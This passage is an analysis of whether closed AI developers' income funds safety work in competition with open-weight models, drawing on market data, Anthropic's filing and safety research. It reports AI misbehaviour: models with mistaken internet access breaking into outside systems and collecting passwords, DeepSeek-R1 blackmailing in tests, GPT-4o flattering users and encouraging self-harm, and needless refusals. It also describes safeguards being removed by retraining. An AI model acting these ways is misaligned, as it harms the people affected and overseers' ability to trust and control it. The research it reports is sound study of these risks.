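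The effect on closed developers' income depends heavily on why customers left $25 billion unclaimed. If closed models are better in ways that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability or support, their developers can keep charging more for them. If customers just hadn't tried open models, that income was likely to disappear once they did. Tunguz (2025) favoured the first explanation. He reported that even large price differences on OpenRouter did not fully shift demand, and concluded that closed developers kept pricing power for the most important work.

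Habit now has less influence on which models customers use, at least among software developers. Of the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens on Vercel in both June and July 2026, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, and three in five changed at least a quarter. Clubic reports that six in ten of the teams that changed model also changed developer. Customers who reconsider their choice this often and still pay eight times as much per token for closed models presumably find those models better, so closed developers can rely on these customers only while their models stay better.

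### How far one platform represents the market

Vercel's gateway attracts software developers who want to switch models easily, since switching there takes one line of code. A hospital with a two-year contract and staff trained on Claude can't switch as quickly. Vercel's data also leave out customers who buy directly from the company that makes the model, a gap Tunguz notes in OpenRouter's data. Since Anthropic and OpenAI make many of their sales directly, data from both marketplaces probably overstate open models' share of the market.

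Vercel's method introduces errors in both directions. Its analysts value every request at the developer's list price, so discounts don't appear. In the July report, they count only models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu as open, which leaves out open models from Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't appear either.

Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) covers a wider range of businesses and makes open models look much less important. It uses payments to platforms that host many models as a rough measure of open-model use. In June, only 5.8 percent of businesses that bought AI paid such a platform, up from 4.5 percent in January. Of those platform customers, 93.2 percent also paid Anthropic and 85.8 percent paid OpenAI. Those platform customers' median spending on AI was about 23 times that of the median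 AI-buying business and had risen 21 percent in a month.

These businesses were using open models in addition to closed ones. But the survey predates Kimi K3, and a business can keep paying Anthropic while sending it less work. Heavy users also matter most to income, because the top 1 percent of Ramp's businesses account for about 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from all businesses on Ramp. If only that group learns to use open models well, closed developers could lose much of their income even if few businesses use open models.

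### Closed rivals, cheaper computing and the missing comparison

Closed developers compete on price with one another and with their own cheaper models. In July, GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest GPT-5 model, accounted for 85 percent of the tokens OpenAI added on Vercel's gateway, and the average price of an OpenAI token fell to 58 percent of its June level. The average price across the gateway fell by 13.6 percent that month because customers moved to cheaper models, including closed ones. It would have stayed roughly steady if they had kept the same mix of models as in June.

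Better chips and more efficient software would also have reduced prices without competition from open models. When running a model becomes cheaper, competing developers pass on some of the saving, and their income needn't suffer if their costs have fallen as much as their prices. Much of the 97 percent price drop Morningstar reported may come from such progress, which restricting open weights would not reverse.

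A shortage of computing power may have hidden some of the effect of open models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Suppose a closed developer can serve 100 customers and 130 want to buy. If 10 of them leave for an open model, the developer still serves 100 and loses nothing, except perhaps the chance to raise its price. Once it has computing power to spare, it loses a sale each time a customer leaves, so open models might start to reduce its income even if they don't improve.

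Vercel's September figures are not enough to estimate how much open models reduced closed developers' income, because the answer depends on what customers would otherwise have done. Open models accounted for 71 percent of tokens and 23 percent of spending. If customers had spent the same dollars on closed models instead, closed developers would have earned 30 percent more. If they had bought the same number of tokens at the average closed price, closed developers would have earned about three and a half times as much. If customers had not done the work at all, closed developers would have earned nothing extra.

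The middle figure in dollars, 30 percent, is not an estimate either, but the highest is surely wrong. Few people who sort emails with DeepSeek's cheapest model would pay eight times as much for the same job. Many would switch to GPT-5-Nano, which in July cost about 2.7 times as much per token as DeepSeek's model. Their money would go to OpenAI, not Anthropic, which sells nothing at the bottom of the market. A restriction would therefore help some closed developers more than others, and not in proportion to their safety spending.

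Nobody has observed a market with frontier closed models and no open ones, so every estimate of the loss depends on a guess about what customers would do without open models. The November chip rule may allow a rough test. If it delays the next Chinese open models while American closed developers carry on, economists could compare closed developers' prices for tasks where open models had been strong with their prices for other tasks. If prices recovered mainly in the first group, open models had probably been holding them down.

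## Whether developers' income becomes safety spending

If open-weight models took a tenth of a closed developer's income, safety work would lose a meaningful amount of money, according to the fourth step of the income claim. Checking this directly would require knowing what the developer spent on safety before and after the loss, and frontier developers don't usually publish either figure. The available evidence is indirect, and much of it concerns Anthropic, whose stock market filing disclosed its finances in October 2026.

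### What counts as safety spending

A developer that cared only about profit would still pay for much of what counts as safety investment. If thieves copied Claude's weights, they could sell the same model, so Anthropic would guard the weights even if nobody could use them to build a weapon. A model that invents fewer legal precedents is safer for a lawyer's clients and also easier to sell. Much alignment research teaches models to do what people ask, which is what customers pay for. Even work on refusals can be commercial, because reducing needless refusals makes a model more useful to customers, just as making it more capable does.

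Safety work that raises sales will continue as long as it pays for itself, even if the developer earns less overall. The fourth step therefore mostly concerns safety work that a developer would not do for profit alone.

Estimates of a developer's safety spending can differ several-fold depending on what counts as safety work. Imagine a developer with 200 people in what it calls its safety division. Seventy protect the weights and internal systems, 60 make answers more reliable, 50 do alignment research, and 20 test whether models could help someone make a weapon. The developer can truthfully report 200 safety staff. A critic who leaves out everything with an obvious commercial use might count only 45, made up of the 20 testers and half of the alignment researchers. If the developer then moved 40 alignment researchers into security, its own count would still be 200, even though it had given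 up most of its alignment research.

Safety delays are even harder to find in a company's accounts. A developer that holds a model back for a month loses some sales, but its accounts don't record the delay as a safety cost.

### Anthropic's computing bill

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express. That was 55 percent of its revenue, down from 201 percent a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated how the company divided this money:

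| Use of computing, first half of 2026 | Cost |
|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude | $0.64 billion at most |
| Training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion at least |

Safety work could fall under any of these headings. An alignment experiment is research, while a filter that checks customers' requests for signs of misuse probably adds to the cost of serving them. Anthropic runs its computing power as a single shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the pool between training, research and customers. None of the press accounts of the filing cited in this section, including the one in Tom's Hardware, gives a separate figure for safety. The published figures are compatible with safety taking 1 percent of the computing in the table's last row, which would have cost about $59 million over the half year, or 10 percent, which would have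 cost nearly $600 million.

The cost of Anthropic's donation programme, by contrast, is public. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts it at $2.1 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about 6 percent of operating expenses. A company could disclose its safety spending in the same way if it chose a definition and used it every year.

The filing does show that computing power is scarce at Anthropic, which matters for the fourth step. The company told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power. On Tom's Hardware's figures, each dollar of computing used to serve customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue, so moving $100 million of computing from customers to safety experiments might cost Anthropic about $680 million in sales. This estimate is rough because it uses an average and because Anthropic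 could take the computing from training instead.

Strong customer demand gives Anthropic more money for safety research, but it also means that running safety experiments uses processors that could be serving paying customers. If enough customers left for open models, Anthropic would have spare processors, and safety experiments would no longer displace sales. The company would still be paying for most of its processors, because many of its contracts require payment whether or not customers use Claude. A moderate loss of customers could therefore leave more computing power for safety work, depending on how much of the spare capacity Anthropic chose to use for training its next model.

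thezvi, whose newsletter went through the filing closely, thinks that training would have a strong claim. He reads Anthropic's core business plan as getting AI to improve AI, and notes the company's warning that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. An extra dollar of income may therefore go to capabilities first.

### Cash and commitments

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). According to thezvi, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held about $132 billion of it at the end of June.

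Anthropic has since raised much more through its IPO. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that they opened 34 percent above the $83 offer price, then lost part of the gain. Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion from the offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Adding that to the September balance gives about $211 billion, before subtracting whatever the company spent in between.

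Losses from price competition have been small compared with these sums. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is less than half a percent of its cash. Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion over the same period, so Anthropic did not respond to lower prices by spending less overall. A company with this much cash doesn't have to cut safety research because of a bad quarter.

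A long stagnation would be more dangerous because Anthropic has about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to a 2 November amendment to the filing. CNN Chile reports that about $447.5 billion of this falls before the end of 2030, an average of roughly $105 billion a year. Revenue in the third quarter was running at about $68 billion a year. If it stopped growing there, these commitments would exceed revenue by $37 billion a year, even before salaries, and $211 billion would cover that gap for less than six years.

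Anthropic would then resemble the company in the earlier worked example, where training costs stayed the same and the whole loss came out of the money left after training. It can decide not to hire another alignment researcher, but it can't cancel most of its computing contracts. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* says more generally that these commitments could leave the company short of money if customer growth falters. The income argument is therefore much more convincing when applied to a lasting loss of growth than to the price cuts seen so far.

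Supporters of the argument can reply that the cash itself depends on expected income. Investors paid $83 a share because they thought Anthropic would one day earn enormous profits. If open models made those profits look unlikely, the company would find it harder to raise money again. This is a fair reply, but it explains only how a developer might become poorer, not what it would then cut.

A change in a developer's profit is weak evidence of a change in its safety spending. In the third quarter, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it bought $5 billion of computing at short notice and recorded $2 billion of charges for matching donations. Neither has any clear connection to open-weight models. The loss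 alone doesn't show that safety budgets were under pressure, because Anthropic was mostly paying a premium to serve customers it would otherwise have turned away.

### OpenAI's Superalignment promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The commitment was unusually specific, and one of the few an outsider could in principle have checked.

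The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported the same month that the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

OpenAI's revenue was growing fast throughout this period, so lost income can't explain why the promised safety work didn't get its computing power. The growth may have contributed to the shortfall by making processors more valuable to the product teams. This is one case, and OpenAI continued to do other safety research. Some of the work also moved to Anthropic, which Leike joined within weeks to lead similar research.

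Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have mattered less over time, because it applied only to the computing power secured by mid-2023. If a developer's computing power tripled every year, 20 percent of the original amount would be less than 1 percent of the total after three years. To keep pace with income, a commitment would have to be a share of current spending.

### The pledge to pause

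Anthropic had made a different kind of promise, to wait until safeguards were ready. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research centre GovAI, that the old policy set capability levels and the safeguards each one required. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to stop.

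The company removed this pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. thezvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Anthropic's revenue was growing very quickly at the time, so this is another case where rising income did not protect a costly commitment. But the new condition fits the lead-time argument well. If Anthropic will pause only when it is comfortably ahead, anything that lengthens its lead makes a pause more likely. The difficulty for supporters of restrictions is again that Anthropic's nearest competitors, OpenAI and Google, are also closed developers.

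Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a promise of more disclosure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to publishing reports on its models' risks, with some redactions, and to seeking outside review of those reports. Anthropic also keeps a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. On 2 April it reported in its change log that it had met two of these goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of its directors, the power to request external review of the risk reports.

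These goals describe work, so they are better evidence of safety activity than a budget would be. But Anthropic chooses the goals and decides when it has met them. The roadmap also can't show whether the company would have done the same work with less money.

Stricter safeguards can put customers off. For example, a developer may have to keep records of conversations to catch someone planning an attack over several weeks, but business customers would rather it deleted them. In October, thezvi noted that some customers disliked the data retention terms for Anthropic's Fable model. If those terms came from this safety work, Anthropic accepted some lost sales in return for better monitoring.

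Anthropic may soon face a harder test of whether its income becomes safety spending. The November amendment to the filing says the company may soon meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to Rijo, this would trigger additional safety rules. Anthropic would then have to implement them within months of taking billions of dollars from public shareholders.

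### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training exercises in 2026, after a failure of its own. An outside test environment had mistakenly given its models internet access, and The Indian Express reports that four of them then entered other organisations' systems without permission. One collected passwords and read a person's private information.

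The company also told investors that it had delayed the first stage of training a new, advanced model by more than a month to improve protection against theft. This is probably the largest safety cost in the filing. Because Anthropic earns most of its income from recent models, the delay could be expensive. Anthropic acknowledges that it needs increasingly capable models to attract customers, and that stronger safeguards can delay them.

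Both decisions are hard to classify. Protection against theft keeps dangerous weights from criminals, but it also keeps a valuable product from competitors, so a company with no interest in safety might have accepted the same delay. Suspending the cybersecurity tests made another accident less likely, but the tests were also safety work, and without them Anthropic learned less for a while about what its models could do.

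The accidents prompted one of these pauses, and the risk of theft prompted the other. Nothing in the accounts suggests that Anthropic needed a certain level of income before it could afford them, though a rich company can still bear a month's delay more easily than a poor one.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to train and release new systems. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He also said that being in a stronger financial position increased the company's resolve. This is close to the income argument, but he was talking about money from investors and did not mention open-weight models.

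The filing gave thezvi a different impression. He concluded that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow frontier development on its own, because it thinks this would achieve nothing unless the whole industry joined in. He also thought the filing understated the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies have good reason to sound ordinary in a document for investors, and a chief executive has good reason to sound principled on the day of a listing, so neither text reliably predicts what Anthropic will do. The month it gave up to improve security is better evidence.

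### Who decides after the listing

Shareholders usually press a public company to cut spending that doesn't bring in profit, but Anthropic's public shareholders have little power to insist. According to The Tech Portal, the seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders can't outvote either of them, so they can't force the company to close its alignment team, or to reopen it if the founders closed it.

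Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This lets directors defend a safety budget that lowers profits, but it doesn't specify how large that budget should be. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts interviewed by the Associated Press said the arrangement gives the company wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

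This structure weakens the link between income and safety spending. The founders could maintain safety research through several bad years, or they could spend every extra dollar on a larger training run. Because they hold so much control, their intentions would be more useful for forecasting safety spending than the company's profit margin.

### Comparing closed and open-weight developers

If income from closed weights pays for safety, closed developers should do better on safety than open-weight ones. The AI Safety Index offers a rough comparison. It is produced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. The institute asks a panel of outside experts to grade developers in areas including risk assessment, published safety frameworks and disclosure. The experts rely on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire.

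In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies (xAI, Meta, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu) all received grades around a D. Most of these five were known for publishing weights, so at first sight the pattern fits the income argument.

xAI kept its best models closed and still scored about as badly as the open-weight developers. Meta had far more income than Anthropic, which made $4.6 billion in 2025, but received a much lower safety grade. If lack of money were the main limit on safety work, Meta should have been near the top. Anthropic's founders started the company largely because they were concerned about AI risk, and that seems to explain its grade better than its revenue does.

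The index is also an imperfect basis for this comparison. Companies score higher for publishing their policies and answering questions, so a developer that tests carefully but says little may get a poor grade. Chinese developers work under national AI rules and have less of a tradition of publishing voluntary safety policies, which could lower their scores for reasons unrelated to whether they release their weights. Published frameworks can also change, as Anthropic's did two months after these grades came out. The grades predate Kimi K3 and Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed.

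Safety staffing would be a useful check, but developers don't report it in a comparable way. thezvi found a total headcount of about 5,300 at Anthropic in the filing and gave no number for safety staff. Even with reliable figures for every company, comparing them couldn't show that closed weights cause better safety work, because the companies differ too much in age, wealth, location and founding purpose. It would be more informative to check whether a single developer's safety work grew after it changed policy, as Meta did when it began keeping its best model private.

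### What customers will pay for

A developer could have a commercial reason to spend on safety even if its owners didn't care about the public. Anthropic presents itself to business customers as the careful choice, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A hospital that fears a scandal may well pay more for a model it trusts. If so, safety spending brings in income and doesn't need separate funding.

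As with paid upkeep, this works best for failures that customers can see. If Claude can't fix a bug and a competing model can, the customer finds out in minutes and switches. A failure such as an AI system blackmailing an employee is rare, so a developer whose model has never done this has trouble proving its model is safer than one that has done it once. The customer may decide to avoid AI altogether, and a large enough disaster would leave customers no chance to switch developers.

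One developer's caution therefore also benefits its competitors. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident with any frontier AI could harm its business through public backlash and new regulation, even if its own models were not involved. Likewise, when Anthropic prevents an accident, OpenAI and Google keep customers they might have lost.

In a hypothetical case, four developers of equal size each stand to lose $10 billion in sales if any one of them has a major accident. One could spend $200 million on a project that would reduce its own chance of an accident by 1 percentage point. The project is worth $100 million to that developer (1 percent of $10 billion) and $400 million to the four together, not counting harm to the public. The developer doesn't go ahead, even though it can easily afford to. Extra income would not change the decision unless it also increased what the developer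 stood to lose.

A restriction on open weights might increase the income each developer stands to lose, which gives the income argument some support. If it raised each developer's potential loss from $10 billion to $11 billion, the safety project would be worth $110 million to each developer. The incentive grows in proportion to the income at risk, but it would still be far too weak for a developer to fund the project. A single developer with the whole market and $40 billion to lose would pay for the project at once. That is an argument for monopoly, which has other dangers, and restricting open weights would not create a monopoly while several closed developers remained.

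Developers lose little by sharing some kinds of safety work. If an accident at one developer hurts them all, each has a reason to publish methods that make accidents less likely, while keeping methods that improve performance secret. Open-weight developers can use the published methods too, so a safety technique funded by Anthropic's customers may end up in a free Chinese model, and Anthropic may welcome that. But a developer that can use other companies' research for free also has less reason to fund its own, so the industry could share its safety research widely and still do too little of it.

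Competition from open models might also weaken safety without reducing any developer's safety budget. Kreps told the Associated Press that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have become much more circumspect about dangerous questions, and she wondered whether the companies would rethink some of those guardrails as they face Chinese open models that will probably answer anything. She gave no example of this happening. The pressure would come mainly from customers who find refusals annoying, since a bank that wants a cautious model has no reason to switch to a less cautious one. Some of those customers have good reason to be annoyed, as Hugging Face did when closed models refused to analyse its attack logs. A developer could win such customers back by making its models refuse less often, which would cost almost nothing and would not appear in its safety budget.

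## What open and closed releases have shown about safety

A developer's safety budget matters less if outside researchers can do similar work without that money. This depends partly on whether the work requires a model's weights or only its outputs.

### Research that needs weights

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared more than 250 papers that relied on access to weights with more than 130 that used closed models. It sorted the research into eight kinds of use, five of which are possible only with weights. These five include compressing a model so that it needs less computing power, combining it with another model, and training it further to widen its general knowledge. Fine-tuning (extra training for a particular task) and examining a model's internals also mostly require weights, because developers of closed models offer only limited versions of either. The eighth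 use, prompting (sending a model inputs and studying its outputs), works on any model, and researchers with closed models relied on it almost entirely.

Prompting is enough for a lot of safety work, including many tests of what a model can do and what it refuses. But it can't easily show whether a model that refuses has lost a dangerous ability or still has it. To find out, a researcher has to retrain the model or look inside it. A closed developer can let chosen outsiders do this. For example, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research employee-level access in 2024.

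Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders reproduce only some results. Anyone with the weights can repeat an experiment on the finished model, but repeating the training also requires the data and the training code, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges. Outsiders can therefore check a developer's claim that a published model refuses certain requests, but they often can't check the developer's explanation of why it refuses them.

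### How much safety research uses open models

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a LessWrong post, gives a rough count of how often safety research uses open and closed models. It covers 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, which an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified. Of the 330 papers eligible for a comparison of model access, 90 percent used at least one open model (64 percent used both open and closed models, and 26 percent used only open ones). The other 10 percent used only closed models.

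Some safety studies that used open models did not need access to the weights. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would act against the organisation they worked for, and the open model DeepSeek-R1 resorted to blackmail in 79 percent of trials of the main scenario. A hosted copy of R1 could have been used for this test. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) disturbed the internal activity of three models, including Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat, to provoke bad behaviour, and trained them to resist it. This required access to the models' internals, which a service that only returns answers does not provide.

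The post also scored 477 of the contributions on whether their main result depended on a frontier model. Only 2.7 percent did. Another 33 percent benefited from stronger models without needing them, and the remaining 64 percent used weaker models or none. The shares varied widely by field. Weaker models were enough for 87 percent of the papers on interpretability, the study of models' internals. Research on supervising untrustworthy models depended on frontier models most often, at 8.9 percent, presumably because a weak model can't do much to evade supervision.

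This weakens one objection to restricting frontier weights. If a government blocked the release of weights for the next model like Kimi K3 but left older models available, most of this research could continue for at least a few years. Influential work would lose more, since 55 percent of the most cited quarter of the papers needed or benefited from stronger models, compared with 36 percent of all the papers.

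The same data give some support to the first step of the income claim, that safety work depends on frontier developers' income. Frontier developers were involved in 36 percent of the contributions whose authors' affiliations were known, and in 52 percent of the most cited ones. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because citations partly reflect how well known a company is and a language model did the scoring. Even so, universities and non-profits would find it hard to replace that work quickly.

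Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles across the sciences and found about 157,000 that used language models for research between January 2023 and June 2026. Of the 2026 papers that relied on a single family of models, 44 percent used an open-weight one, and 87 percent of those that used several families included at least one open-weight family.

Half of the single-family papers that chose an open model used Alibaba's Qwen, while use of Llama was falling. A rule that cut researchers off from Chinese models would therefore remove the open family they use most. Moonshot's Kimi models, which are much closer to the frontier, were chosen in only 19 of 16,125 single-family papers. Publication takes time and Kimi K3 came later, but so far scientists seem to care more about whether they can afford to run a model than whether it is the strongest.

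### Filtering what a model learns

Most safeguards train a finished model not to output information it has learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer could instead prevent the model from learning that information.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from ordinary data. For the others, a program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with risky biology. The strictest version discarded everything the program flagged, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training set. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

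The researchers then asked the models harmless biology questions as a proxy for the knowledge someone would need to make a weapon. In the harder version of the test, where a model rates each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge or common sense.

The researchers then attacked their own models by retraining them on the missing biology. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's handling of harmful material. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, so a business that adapted such a model to its own documents might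 remove the safeguard by accident.

A filtered model still answered well when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer, a weakness that matters more as models learn to search the web. Adding circuit breaking fixed this, but no defence in the study held up when the model was both retrained and given a helpful passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can find the right passage may not need the model. How serious the weakness is depends largely on whether a model that knows no biology searches as badly as a person who knows none, which seems plausible but remains untested in large models.

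The result may not apply to frontier models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as these models, and larger models may need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each document. A separate study of OpenAI's gpt-oss found one form of filtering ineffective. Filtering whole fields, such as dangerous biology, has generally worked better than filtering attitudes, such as a willingness to insult people. Filtering may never work well for hacking, because expert defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

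*Deep Ignorance* is still good evidence that important safety research can come from outside the companies that sell frontier models. Its researchers worked at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, and they published their models and training data for others to build on. But they relied on a closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write some of the test questions. The low cost of filtering is also encouraging, because companies that give models away may have little money for safety. Filtering at 1 percent of the training cost would add $1 million to a $100 million run, though the developer would also have to accept a model that is less useful to vaccine researchers.

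### What publishing takes out of a developer's hands

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) sets out 16 unsolved problems in making open models safer, ranging from choosing training data to finding out where a model has ended up. Most arise because a developer gives up control of a model when it publishes the weights.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that it had become excessively flattering and would encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

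Developers who publish a model's weights have no record of how people use it, so researchers are working on ways to trace published models. One method hides a watermark in the model, but current watermarks can disappear when users compress the model or merge it with another. Another infers a model's ancestry from its weights, but covering Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. These methods might eventually show where a model has spread, but they wouldn't show what someone did with it on a private computer.

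Filters that run alongside a published model are easy to switch off. Safeguards inside the model can be retrained away, and developers can only hope to make that expensive. It is unclear whether they can make it expensive enough to deter attackers. A determined attacker might easily afford the computing for thousands of steps of retraining, so a model that withstands that many may still not be secure.

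Casper and colleagues checked what developers had reported about such protections for ten of the most downloaded open models of 2025, one from each of ten organisations:

| Protection | Models whose documents mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
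| Tracing copies and altered versions | 0 |

Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, for gpt-oss. Developers may do more than they report, so the table is a better measure of disclosure than of practice. But if the other developers do test for tampering, they are not disclosing something that would reassure their critics. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for this kind of worst-case testing.

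Casper and colleagues think private companies have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models. A safeguard that only slows attackers down is hard to sell, and the benefit goes mostly to people who never use the model.

### Knowledge that a developer can remove

The research by AE Studio and Anthropic that Dario Amodei mentioned in July aims to keep dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can delete. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, GRAM, which adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, for each sensitive subject. The model learns from general text in roughly the usual way. When it trains on virology, most of the learning happens in the virology module and the rest of the model changes less or not at all, so knowledge of virology collects in that module.

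In the most realistic experiment, a model with 800 million weights was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a subject's module removed the knowledge nearly as well as never teaching it, and left the model about as good at everything else. The removal also held up well when the researchers retrained the model on the missing material. A method that suppressed the knowledge after training did much worse, and retraining brought nearly all of it back. Larch's developer in the earlier invented example relied on removal after training, so in practice it might have had more trouble getting its model below the threshold.

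A developer can already make several versions of a model by training each one on different data, but this would be extremely expensive for a frontier model. One GRAM run with four modules can yield 16 versions, because each module can be kept or deleted. The developer could publish the version with no modules and sell the full one to vetted laboratories. It would have to delete the modules before publishing, since anyone with the complete file could use them. This might make open releases safer, and also easier to pay for because the developer would still have something to sell.

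That prospect is some way off. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion weights. Larger models lost more from deletion, relative to complete models, but they still had more knowledge of the deleted subjects than smaller models did. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the experiments measured how well models predict text, not how well they perform real tasks. Some dangerous abilities may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will.

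### The British comparison on cyber tasks

A government can also measure how long defenders have before an ability found in closed models appears in models anyone can download. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first comparison of open and closed models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

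AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The tasks ranged in difficulty from those suited to a data analyst with little knowledge of security to those suited to a specialist with more than ten years' experience. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours.

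| Open model | Closest closed models on the short tasks | Result on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concluded that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower end matches Epoch's general estimate of four months. AISI puts less trust in the network results because it used fewer networks, and because a model can get stuck if it lacks either hacking skill or the ability to plan a long task. The networks were also undefended, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

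The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28 on the short tasks that both solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on its set, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but it usually complied when AISI repeated the request.

AISI warns against inferring anything about other abilities from these results. A model that is five months behind at hacking could be two years behind in biology, or not behind at all. The comparison also doesn't predict whether open models will keep up. The open models in it had only caught up with closed models from before April 2026, when two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances AISI had seen.

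The government tests that found Kimi K3 well below the frontier gave an early indication that open models had not yet matched the April advances. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, measured the model's ability to exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. Because this was a different test, the result doesn't translate into a lag in months.

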